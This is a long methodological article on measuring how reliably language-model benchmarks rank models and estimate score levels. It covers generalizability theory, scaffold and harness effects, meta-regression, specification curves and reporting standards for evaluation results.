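Analysts can estimate several sources of error together with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial, describes the theory as a way to estimate how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that a researcher would consider equally acceptable. The tutorial applies it to language models that rate how appropriately people use a second language. The ratings can vary with the prompt, the model and the individual call. Repeating a call with the same prompt and model shows how consistent the ratings are, but not whether another prompt would give the same ratings. Similarly, running one harness ten times does not show what results a different harness would produce.

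The theory divides the variation in scores into components. Some are differences between models, items or scaffolds. Others are interactions, such as the model-by-scaffold variance, which measures how far scaffolds favour some models over others. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this approach to tests of AI agents. For ranking models that all attempt the same items in the same scaffolds, their formula for the generalizability coefficient is

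G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model by item)/n + V(model by scaffold)/a + V(residual)/(n × a)],

where V is a variance, n is the number of items and a is the number of scaffolds. The numerator is the variation between models that persists across items and scaffolds. The other terms in the denominator are errors that can change the ranking. G is also the square of the correlation between the measured scores and the scores the models would get averaged over all such items and scaffolds.

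In an invented example, the variances on the log-odds scale are 1.0 for models, 0.5 for model by item, 0.5 for model by scaffold and 3.29 for the residual. The last figure, π²/3, is the standard value for pass-or-fail results on this scale. With 500 items and one scaffold,

G = 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.001 + 0.5 + 0.007) = 0.66.

The items already contribute almost nothing to the error, so adding more barely helps.

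| Items | Scaffolds | Attempts per model | G | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 0.89 | 89% |
| 125 | 4 | 500 | 0.88 | 89% |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.94 | 92% |

*The invented example. The last column assumes normally distributed scores.*

A tester who can run 500 attempts per model would therefore get a more reliable ranking from 50 items in each of ten scaffolds than from 500 items in one. This comparison doesn't include the work of setting up each scaffold, which may take more effort than running the attempts.

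### Ranking agents and ranking models

Hardy and colleagues used data from 22 benchmarks. Their main results come from the nine on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They counted the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

The estimated coefficient for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 across the nine benchmarks, while the coefficient for ranking the models alone ranged from 0.148 to 0.841.

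| Benchmark | Task | Model with scaffold | Model alone | Model alone, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing research | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| τ-bench Airline | Customer service | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Programming contests | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
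| Online-Mind2Web | Using live websites | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

*Generalizability coefficients for six of the nine benchmarks, from Hardy and colleagues.*

The two coefficients differ in how they treat scaffolds. For a fixed combination, differences between scaffolds, and how well each suits a model, are part of what the test measures. Their variance therefore counts in the numerator instead of as error, and all the remaining error shrinks as the number of items grows. In the invented example, if scaffolds and the item-by-scaffold interaction each had a variance of 0.5, 500 items would rank fixed combinations with a coefficient above 0.99.

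Unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for models alone by at most 0.097, which is the increase for τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks, but its coefficient is 0.148, which means that about 63% of pairs of models would be in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing.

CORE-Bench Hard has the highest coefficient for models alone, yet Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 changed places on it between two scaffolds. A high coefficient describes the ranking as a whole and does not guarantee the order of any particular pair.

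The estimates for models alone are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, usually a general-purpose one and one built for the benchmark. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on the ranking, which for Online-Mind2Web was 0.151 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577).

A coefficient also depends on which models the test includes. If the models in the invented example were more alike, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1.0, the coefficient for 500 items and one scaffold would fall from 0.66 to 0.33, even though the errors would be the same size. A benchmark with a low coefficient on a leaderboard of similar leading models may still separate a strong model from a weak one.

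All these benchmarks measure whether agents complete tasks, not whether they do so safely. The harm rates that Feng and colleagues found for coding agents suggest that scaffolds can also change how models rank on safety.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

A model may do well on one benchmark for reasons that do not carry over to others. Only tasks from other benchmarks can average out this advantage. Hardy and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of tasks, the error from such advantages is inversely proportional to the number of benchmarks, while the other errors do not change. Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks therefore makes the ranking more reliable whenever models' relative performance differs between benchmarks. The proof assumes that all the benchmarks are equally informative and require no extra resources to set up.

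They estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the coefficient from about 0.44 to 0.75. Their average estimates of the variances allow a rough check: 0.608 for models, 0.270 for model by benchmark, 0.130 for model by scaffold and 0.303 for the combination of all three. With one scaffold and many tasks, one benchmark gives

0.608 / (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) = 0.46.

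Using nine benchmarks divides the second and fourth variances by nine and raises the coefficient to 0.76. Also using three scaffolds would raise it to about 0.88.

Testing broadly can also cost less. The full set of runs on the nine benchmarks cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71. They also drew 500 random samples of 15 tasks per benchmark. The resulting rankings correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, and the same model came first in 83% of the draws. A small sample therefore preserves most of the full ranking, though these results don't show whether the full ranking is correct.

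Rankings based on estimates that adjusted for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks agreed better with four other agent leaderboards than rankings based on plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and chance could explain the advantage on any one leaderboard.

The reliability of the pooled ranking depends on which benchmarks are included as well as how many. Leaving out CORE-Bench Hard reduced reliability more than leaving out any other benchmark, because that benchmark separated the models most clearly.

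Pooling benchmarks is useful only for a claim that covers all of them. A company that wants a customer-service agent needs to know which model is best at customer service, including any advantage a model has only on that task. A safety ranking that pools bias, refusal and sycophancy would describe average performance across all three and could hide a serious weakness in one.

### Why a threshold is harder than a ranking

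Suppose three models give safe responses to 93%, 88% and 84% of items in one harness, and a second harness lowers every score by eight points, to 85%, 80% and 76%. The ranking is unchanged. But if a regulator requires at least 82%, all three models pass in the first harness and only one passes in the second.

The ranking formula leaves out effects common to all models because they cancel when the analyst compares models, but these effects count as error in a claim about a model's level. For such a claim, the denominator must also include the variances for items, scaffolds and item by scaffold. In the invented example, the scaffold and item-by-scaffold variances are 0.5 each. If the item variance is 4.0, the coefficient with 500 items and one scaffold falls from 0.66 for the ranking to 0.50 for the level. Nearly all of the drop comes from the scaffold variance, since 500 items average out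 most of the rest. With four scaffolds, the coefficient for the level rises to 0.79.

Hardy and colleagues found lower coefficients for levels than for rankings on all nine benchmarks. On several, the coefficient for levels stayed near zero even as they added tasks. These values are not directly comparable with those in the table because the analysis uses percentages instead of log-odds. Hardy and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration, but they still conclude that the leaderboard's data cannot support reliable absolute scores.

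A regulator can avoid much of the problem by naming the harness in the rule. Every model is then tested with the same items, scaffold and scoring, and the 82% threshold applies only to that procedure. A model that passes could still fall below 82% in the product that people use. If the regulator replaces the items each year to stop developers from training on them, a model could fail because the new set is harder, even if its behaviour has not changed.

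Common effects cancel in a ranking only if every model runs under the same conditions. Published scores often come from a different harness for each developer, so a harness that lowers scores by eight points would affect only the models tested in it. In the invented example, if each model ran in one scaffold chosen separately, the ranking coefficient would be about 0.50 instead of 0.66, making the ranking about as unreliable as the score levels.

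### How a half-per-cent share can hide large effects

Gringras divided the variation in the scaffold experiment's 60,112 results into shares.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model by benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold by benchmark | 1.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.5% |
| Remaining variation | 77.6% |

*Shares of the variation in safe and unsafe results, from Gringras. They do not add up to 100% because some combinations have fewer results than others.*

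Scaffolds account for only 0.5% of the variation, and benchmarks account for about 33 times as much. This small share is consistent with the finding that map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, because single results vary much more than average rates do. Each result is either safe or unsafe, so with an average safe rate of about 74%, the variance of single results is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The average rates for direct calls and the three scaffolds lie between 68.6% and 75.9%, and their variance is only about 0.0009, or roughly 0.5% of 0.19. Even if three scaffolds had safe rates of 75% and a fourth had 55%, the scaffold share would be under 4%.

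The scaffold share is also small because it reflects only average effects. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's overall safe rate by 15.5 points and DeepSeek V3.2's by 15.1, but raised Llama 4's by 0.9 and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.8. The interaction shares reflect some of these differences, but they are also small compared with the variation between single results.

Opposite effects can cancel out even within one model. Scaffolds explained only 0.1% of the variation in Llama 4's results because its gains on some benchmarks offset its losses on others. On a typical benchmark, its best and worst safe rates across the four configurations were still 13.6 points apart. The largest range for any model on one benchmark was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on TruthfulQA. A company choosing a scaffold for DeepSeek should look at that range rather than the 0.5%.

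The 15.1% of variance due to benchmarks mostly reflects how hard each benchmark is and what it counts as safe. With direct calls, 83.5% of TruthfulQA responses were safe, compared with 33.8% on the sycophancy test. Replacing the sycophancy test with an easier one would reduce the benchmark share without making the models or scaffolds any more consistent. Differences in difficulty do not change a ranking of models that all take the same tests. For rankings, the 1.9% due to the interaction between model and benchmark matters more, because it reflects differences in how the models rank from test to test.

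### One safety score for five models

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for a composite safety score, averaged over the four benchmarks and four configurations. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. At 0.251, the composite score would put about two-thirds of pairs of models in the right order. The share would be 50%, the same as guessing, at the bottom of the interval and 89% at the top.

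The analysis had only five models, because Gemini 3 Pro lacked valid sycophancy results, and five are too few to estimate how much models differ in general. The estimate varied widely under reasonable changes to the analysis: it was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0 with the data from before Gringras excluded faulty records. All three intervals included zero and extended to at least 0.75.

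The low estimate comes mainly from models' uneven performance across benchmarks. The composite score has an estimated standard deviation of about 2.6 points between models and about 4.5 points from error. Gringras projected that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient to 0.51.

Gringras concludes that the result does not support basing deployment decisions on a single composite score, but does not claim that such a score is worthless. The interval justifies both positions. The interval applies only to these four benchmarks, so it cannot show how reliable a composite of other safety tests would be.

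### Estimating the variances

Analysts usually estimate these variances with a mixed model, a regression that treats some conditions as samples from a larger set. In the version for pass-or-fail results, each item, model and scaffold raises or lowers the log-odds of success, and the analyst estimates how much these effects vary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted this kind of regression to results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the report behind NIST's guidance. The estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, but the intervals for performance on similar questions were narrower. The method needs more assumptions than an average, though analysts can check some of them against the data.

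A mixed model can also show differences between test sets with similar average scores. In an example from NIST, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table questions were more consistent across attempts at the same question but varied more from question to question. New questions would therefore do more to improve the precision of the table score, and repeated attempts would do more for the logic score.

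The UK's AI Security Institute recommends a similar approach in HiBayES, a framework for evaluation data with several levels, such as repeated attempts within questions and questions within subject areas. The institute warns that ignoring these levels can lead an analysis to overstate or understate what a model can do. HiBayES uses Bayesian methods, while evalstats mostly uses conventional ones.

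When there are few scaffolds, estimates of how much they contribute to the variation in results can depend heavily on the method used. Hardy and colleagues applied five methods to results from SWE-bench Verified Mini, which had only two scaffolds, and got estimates ranging from 7% to 65%. They advise treating a conclusion as well supported only if several methods agree on which sources of variation are largest.

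A method can separate the effects of models and scaffolds only if the data include models that run in several scaffolds and scaffolds that test several models. Huang requires this overlap for any claim about a model alone. Hardy and colleagues could link the nine benchmarks because nine of the models appeared on all of them and one scaffold appeared on eight. But 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so the data contain little evidence about how those 11 would perform on the others.

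## Testing which harness differences change the score

When runs differ in their answer formats, parsers and scaffolds, an analyst can check which of these differences go with higher or lower scores. In meta-analysis, a moderator is a feature of a study that might explain its result. Meta-analysts first record the moderators of every study, which is called coding, and then test them statistically.

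### Coding the runs

A codebook lists the moderators, their levels (possible values), and the rules for choosing between levels. The analyst should write it before looking at the scores. Otherwise, an analyst who knows that a borderline run scored unusually low may be tempted to group it with the other low scorers. Cochrane advises reviewers to name the moderators in the study plan, keep their number small and have a reason for each one, ideally from evidence outside the studies under review. A reviewer who thinks of an important moderator later can still test it, but should report that it was added later.

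Two people then code every run independently, compare their codes and settle any disagreements. The share of matching codes can look impressive even if the coders often confuse two levels, so analysts usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders each classify 45 of 50 runs as multiple-choice and five as open-ended. They agree on 42 multiple-choice runs and two open-ended ones, or 88% of the total. If each had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would have agreed on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33.

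Similar raw agreement can give a much higher kappa when the levels are used more evenly. Koc and colleagues compared the ShellBench judge's verdicts with human labels on 278 criteria and found 89.9% agreement. Only about 60% would have matched by chance, so kappa was 0.75. If two coders get a low kappa for a moderator, its coding rule is probably unclear, and the analyst should rewrite the rule and have them code the runs again.

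Every moderator also needs a code for "not reported". Coders should not assume that a tester used the harness's default, because defaults change between versions. The analyst can check whether the missing values affect the result by repeating the analysis with the unreported runs assigned to each level in turn.

### A codebook applied to two BBQ runs

The codebook below has seven moderators and is for runs that score one attempt per item, since a score based on any of several attempts measures a different quantity. The last two columns apply it to two runs on BBQ, the social bias benchmark. One is Gringras's direct run of DeepSeek V3.2, and the other is a run of the older DeepSeek V3 in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026).

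| Moderator | Levels | DeepSeek V3.2 run | DeepSeek V3 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Multiple choice; open-ended; files or actions | Multiple choice | Multiple choice |
| Scoring | Parser; keyword rule; judge; people | Parser | Parser |
| Unparsed responses | Counted as unsafe; dropped; asked again | Counted as unsafe | Asked again |
| Scaffold | None; whole question in every call; question split up; agent with tools | None | None |
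| Response limit | Up to 50 tokens; 51 to 1,000; over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Up to 50 |
| Temperature | 0; above 0; cannot be set | 0 | Above 0 |
| Host | Developer; another company; tester's own computers | Developer | Not reported |

*An illustrative codebook. Every moderator also has the level "not reported".*

Both runs used multiple choice, a parser and no scaffold, but they differed in ways a short summary could miss. DeepSeek V3.2 had 1,024 tokens for an explanation before its answer, while DeepSeek V3 had five tokens and an instruction to respond only with a letter. When too many responses were unusable, Desai and colleagues also repeated requests until fewer than 10% were. A codebook with only the options "counted as unsafe" and "dropped" could not have recorded these repeats.

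The codes still leave out some differences between harnesses. Gringras's parser took the last valid letter in the response, whereas Desai and colleagues scored by exact match. The analyst could split "parser" into several levels to record this, but each level would then contain fewer runs.

### Meta-regression

Meta-regression is a regression in which each data point is a study, or here a run. It extends the random-effects model by adding moderators:

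y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u + e.

For a safety benchmark, y is the log-odds of a safe response in one run. Each x is an indicator that is 1 if the run has a given feature and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient β is the estimated change in log-odds associated with that feature. A moderator with four levels needs three of these indicators, each comparing one level with a reference level. The term u is the part of the run's deviation that the moderators don't explain, and e is chance error.

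Suppose 12 harnesses each run 500 items on one model. Six drop unparsed responses and average about 88% safe, while the other six count them as unsafe and average about 81%. The log-odds are 1.99 and 1.45, so β₁, the difference between them, is −0.54. If the harnesses' true log-odds also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, β₁ has a standard error of about 0.30 and a 95% confidence interval of −1.13 to +0.04. Counting unparsed responses as unsafe might therefore lower an 88% score to about 70% or not lower it at all. With 48 harnesses, the interval would be −0.83 to −0.25, which excludes zero.

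Cochrane advises against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies and suggests, as a rule of thumb, at least ten for each moderator. Even ten is too few if most studies share the same level of a moderator. The codebook above has seven moderators, so it would need at least 70 runs. Those moderators require 16 indicators, so applying the rule to each indicator would require 160.

These runs must come from different harnesses. ShellBench has 84,600 attempts but only five harnesses, so it provides five data points on how a harness feature affects the average score. More attempts would make those data points more precise but would not increase their number.

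Testing many moderators also produces false positives. If none of the seven had an effect and the analyst tested each one independently at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 30%. With 16 indicators, it would be 56%. Cochrane suggests a stricter significance level when reviewers test more than one or two moderators. Dividing 5% by seven would give a level of about 0.7%, but real effects would then be harder to detect.

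A harness feature can change scores even if its coefficient is near zero, because opposite effects on different models can cancel out. In Gringras's sycophancy test, map-reduce had opposite effects on Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4. A meta-regression with a single coefficient for map-reduce would combine these effects and hide the difference. The analyst would need a separate coefficient for each model, and therefore many more runs.

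Averages can hide a relationship in another way. Cochrane gives the example of a treatment that works better for patients of a certain age. If the average age is similar in every trial, comparing the trials' averages will not reveal the pattern. The relationship between trials can even run in the opposite direction to the one within them. Similarly, longer responses might be unsafe more often within every safety run, even if runs with a longer average response have no higher unsafe rate. Results for each item would let the analyst test the relationship directly.

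### When several features change together

Two moderators are confounded if they vary together so closely that an analyst cannot separate their effects. Cochrane describes an analysis in which the success of bone marrow transplants from siblings varied with the donor's age. Siblings tend to be close in age, so the difference was probably due to the patient's age.

Harnesses are prone to this problem because each one combines several choices. For a typical model in ShellBench, the pass rate varied by 8.3 percentage points across the five harnesses. Koc and colleagues caution that changing the harness changes its "prompt, tools, and runtime together", so the comparison does not show which of them causes a difference. They used the same scoring procedure for all five harnesses, but in a collection of published runs, the scoring often changes too.

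For example, suppose six runs use an agent and a judge, and six use direct calls and a parser. If the agent runs score lower, the cause could be the scaffold or the judge, and no regression on these 12 scores can separate their effects. Adding one run with direct calls and a judge would let the software calculate both coefficients, but the result would depend almost entirely on that run. An analyst can spot this problem before fitting a regression by counting the runs with each combination of codes.

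### A comparison of 56 benchmarks

Desai and colleagues used a related method to study what makes two benchmarks rank models alike. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They dropped four benchmarks because the best model scored little better than the median one, and four more because their rankings depended on whether models followed the answer format. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they correlated the two model rankings.

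If subject matter determines the ranking, two refusal benchmarks should rank models similarly even if one is multiple-choice and the other uses a judge. Desai and colleagues tested this with benchmarks of reasoning, reading comprehension and refusal, because each subject had benchmarks in more than one format. For each pair of benchmarks, they predicted the correlation from whether the two shared a subject and whether they shared a format.

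| How the formats were coded | Coefficient for same format | Coefficient for same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, free response with exact match, or free response with a judge | 0.275 | 0.138 |
| Judge or no judge | 0.526 | −0.058 |

*Predictors of how similarly two benchmarks rank models, from Desai and colleagues.*

Shared format was the stronger predictor under both codings, but merging two of the formats changed the coefficient for shared subject from clearly positive to slightly negative. An analyst who chose the levels after seeing these results could have supported either conclusion about subject matter, which is a good reason to define levels in advance.

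The benchmarks in the judge group share a method but not necessarily a judge model, and several have their own judges. When Desai and colleagues rescored four benchmarks with a different general-purpose judge, the gap between the two coefficients stayed at 0.58. The result also held separately for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

Format and subject are confounded in this test because all the judge-scored benchmarks are about refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge. The exception, a multiple-choice test from the safety benchmark SG-Bench, ranked the models more like the other multiple-choice benchmarks did than like the judge-scored refusal benchmarks did. This supports the idea that format matters, but it is only one test.

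General ability may explain part of the result. Capable models tend to do well on both reasoning and comprehension, so these benchmarks would rank models similarly even if their scoring had no effect. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not remove the effect of general ability. A clearer test would give many models the same refusal items in both formats.

Their comparison of bias benchmarks separates subject from design better, because the same benchmark can measure bias about both race and gender. On average, the correlation between a benchmark's race and gender scores was 0.72 higher than the correlation between two benchmarks' scores for the same group. The benchmark's design therefore mattered more than the group it covered. But design here includes the task and the definition of bias as well as the answer format and scoring, so the result does not show that a particular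 harness setting caused the difference.

### Changing settings on purpose

Coding can only use the combinations of settings that testers happened to run. An experimenter can prevent confounding by choosing the combinations. The simplest experiment changes one setting and holds the rest constant. Gringras's test that restored the answer options in map-reduce came close to this, but it also added an instruction.

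Changing one setting shows its effect in one harness, but that effect may depend on the other settings. A factorial experiment checks for this by testing combinations of settings. Desai and colleagues ran a small one with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 Mini on a benchmark for classifying online comments as toxic or not. They varied the number of solved examples in the prompt (none, two or four) and whether the model was instructed to respond only with "True" or "False".

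With the instruction, almost all the responses were usable and accuracy hardly changed with the number of examples. Without it, almost none of the responses were usable when the prompt had no examples, and adding examples helped a great deal. A tester who varied only the examples would conclude that they matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the prompt included the instruction. The examples were half "True" and half "False", and without the instruction they also shifted the model's answers towards that mix, although the correct answer was "False" for 89% of the comments.

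Gringras's main experiment had a full factorial design, in which every model answered every item directly and through each scaffold. Each scaffold ran with the same models and nearly the same items, so its average could not be lower just because testers had used it with weaker models. Gringras could also test whether a scaffold's effect depended on the model or the benchmark. But each scaffold came with its own prompts, so the experiment measured the effect of the scaffold and its prompts together.

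Gringras predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would not affect TruthfulQA scores, but in the experiment map-reduce lowered them sharply. An analyst relying on expectations might have missed this effect. Keeping a codebook short reduces false positives but may leave out a moderator that matters.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. The seven moderators in the codebook have 3,888 combinations of levels, and would still have 128 with only two levels each. A fractional factorial design could estimate the average effect of each moderator from 16 carefully chosen combinations of the 128, if the tester can assume that effects involving three or more moderators at once are negligible. However, some of the effects involving two moderators would be impossible to tell apart.

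Rescoring stored responses reduces the work further. Two of the seven moderators concern only the scoring, so 32 sets of responses, each scored in four ways, would cover all 128 two-level combinations.

An experiment gives stronger evidence about cause than coding does, but only for the models and settings it includes. Published runs may cover hundreds of models, too many to retest. An analyst can use these runs to find moderators that seem important, then test those moderators in an experiment with a few models.

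### Specification curves

The analyst also makes choices, such as which models to include and whether to drop unparsed responses. A specification curve shows how much these choices affect the estimate. The analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice and repeats the analysis for every combination of options. Each combination is one specification, and the curve plots the estimates from all specifications in order of size.

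Gringras identified 29 choices in advance and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 specifications, but ran far fewer. The primary curve has 18 specifications, which combine three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two treatments of unparsed responses. The benchmark sets were all four benchmarks, all except sycophancy, and all except the refusal benchmark. The model sets were all six models, all except Claude Opus 4.6, and all except DeepSeek V3.2.

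The drop in the safe rate with map-reduce was statistically significant in all 18 specifications. The odds ratio for a safe response, comparing map-reduce with direct calls, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, with a median of 0.62. At the median, a safe rate of 75.9% would fall to about 66%. Of the other two scaffolds, multi-agent had a significant effect in 15 specifications and ReAct in 12.

A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices across five models, for 384 specifications. Map-reduce lowered the odds of a safe response in 249 of the 256 specifications that included it, and did so significantly in 233 (91%). The median odds ratio was 0.76, a smaller effect than in the primary curve. Map-reduce therefore lowers measured safety on this mix of benchmarks under most analytic choices, but the size of the effect depends on those choices.

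The direction of the multi-agent scaffold's effect, however, is very sensitive to the method, which someone who read only the main analysis would not know. In that analysis, the scaffold caused a small but significant loss, whereas in the exploratory curve, Gringras reports a significant improvement in 74.2% of specifications.

The share of significant specifications is not the probability that the finding is true. All 18 primary specifications reuse much of the same data, so they are not 18 independent confirmations. The share also depends on which options the analyst lists. Adding ten versions of the analysis that differ only in a minor statistical setting would make the curve look more consistent without adding any evidence. The median of the curve depends on the listed options too, so it is not a better estimate than the result of the planned analysis.

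An analyst who pools runs can draw a similar curve for the coding decisions. For instance, the analyst could treat unreported temperatures as zero or above zero, count two versions of a harness as one harness or two, and include or exclude runs with a response limit under 50 tokens, which gives eight specifications. If the pooled estimate changes mainly with the assumption about temperature, asking the testers for that setting would be more useful than collecting more runs.

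### Planned comparisons across institutions

A team usually builds all its harnesses with the same habits and software, so its experiment may miss differences between teams. Psychologists have addressed this with multi-laboratory replications, in which many laboratories repeat the same experiment with a shared protocol. If results still vary, the laboratories can look for causes that the protocol did not control.

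The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes that has since been renamed, held joint testing exercises in 2024 and 2025. In such exercises, members can agree on models, items and settings before anyone sees a score, whereas analysts of published runs have to accept whatever each tester chose.

How much a joint exercise can explain depends on which harnesses each institute runs. If three institutes test one model on the same items, each using only its own harness, any difference in their scores could come from the harness, the service through which each institute reached the model, or a mistake in setting up the test. If all three use one shared harness instead, they would learn from score differences how well the procedure transfers between institutes, but would learn nothing about other harnesses.

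The institutes could answer both questions with a crossed design, in which each institute runs all three harnesses, for a total of nine runs. If a harness gave a low score at every institute, the harness would be the likely cause. If every harness gave a low score at one institute, the analyst would check that institute's setup and its access to the model. The institutes could also exchange their stored responses and score all nine sets with each harness's scoring procedure. This would produce 27 scores without further calls to the model being tested, and comparing them would show whether a low score came from the responses or from the scoring.

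## What reports leave out and what they must record

An analyst can record a run's answer format, scaffold or temperature only if the tester published it, and most published results leave out such details. Every Eval Ever, the shared database of Batzner and colleagues, holds results for 22,235 models in 31 formats, such as the logs of different harnesses. On average, a format includes the temperature for 23% of its rows and the platform that served the model for 27%, but the platform is missing from 98% of all rows. The two platform figures differ because the average counts every format equally, while a few large formats that rarely include the platform can hold most of the rows.

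*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results. Temperature was missing for 93.9% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the limit on response length was missing for 95.6%. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark where both the developer and an outside tester had published results, the outside testers filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and the developers filled in none. An analyst who drops incomplete runs will therefore lose developers' results first.

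There are also few results to pool, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. About 900 pairs had more than one source. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be noise, because the 5% threshold does not account for chance.

Academic papers have similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to extract details from the full text of nearly 4,800 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Only 18.4% gave the date of the test. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor also cite an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, of which 96.9% gave the model version, but only 49.1% gave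 the exact prompt and 15.1% addressed randomness in the responses.

### A shared format for results

Each record in Every Eval Ever describes one run. The source block identifies who ran the test and whether they were the model's developer or an outsider. The model block identifies the model and the service or software that ran it. The configuration block covers settings such as temperature and stopping rules. The results block gives the scores, their possible range, and whether higher or lower is better, since a score of 0.31 might be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a test of programming. An optional companion file can hold every prompt, response and item score, along with an agent's tool calls.

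Converters automatically translate logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect into this format. Contributors have written other converters for leaderboards. Software then checks that each record has the required fields and valid data types, but it cannot check that the values are correct.

The schema has few required fields, and it records an unknown setting as missing instead of filling in a default. A schema that required both the temperature and the response limit would reject nearly all the results that Reuel and colleagues examined. The drawback is that many partial records show that somebody tested a model but not how.

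The database also keeps conflicting results. According to IBM Research, contributors cannot delete a record or quietly overwrite it, and both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B remain visible. Keeping only the score the maintainers considered correct would have hidden the variation between harnesses that a random-effects analysis has to estimate.

With such records, an analyst can find disagreements, select runs with matching settings and, where the companion file exists, rescore the responses. But a converter can only copy what the original log contains. When Batzner and colleagues lacked details of how a service had run a model, they could see that two scores disagreed but not always why. The database also leaves analysts to remove duplicates. A run that appears in both a paper and a leaderboard may have two records, and an analyst who misses this will count it twice.

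### What reporting standards cover

Several groups have proposed standards for what testers should publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), developed with advice from 23 experts, sets out 28 criteria for developers' reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A report can meet each criterion fully, partly or not at all. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format that summarises a model's results on a single page. Reuel and colleagues built a similarly named system, Evaluation Cards, that displays published results and flags what is missing.

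NIST released its draft guidance on automated benchmark tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. Its voluntary practices cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in its own guidance for third-party testers.

| Standard | Main use | Harness details it covers |
|---|---|---|
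| STREAM | Developers' reports on chemical and biological tests | Number of items, answer format, changes to the benchmark's usual method, judge and its agreement with people, model version, active safeguards, prompting and tools, number of runs |
| EvalCards | One-page summaries of general-purpose models | Benchmark, metric, prompting method |
| Evaluation Cards, minimum for a rerun | Published results of all kinds | Temperature and response limit; for agents, also the harness, plan and limits |
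| International network's guidance | Third-party tests of capabilities | Each change to the procedure, with its reason and effect |

*Harness details in four reporting standards.*

A record with enough detail to rerun an evaluation may not have enough for pooling. For example, a result can meet the minimum in Evaluation Cards by including the temperature and response limit, even if it doesn't identify the judge. Reuel and colleagues separately measure whether readers can interpret a result, using 28 fields. The median benchmark scored 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields.

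The STREAM checklist covers the judge best. For full credit, a report must include an example of the judge's prompt and either give a statistic for the judge's agreement with human graders or another judge, or explain why nobody checked that agreement. But the checklist has no separate item for unparsed responses, which can change a score by several points.

Under the international network's guidance, testers who compare models should always use the same scoring criteria and graders. They may use different prompts if they want to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that does not suit a model reveals little about its abilities. Two testers could follow the guidance and still use different prompts for the same model, so an analyst would need to see both prompts.

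Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed. Of the 23 criteria in their comparison, 16 were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of how the testers prompted the model and what tools it had.

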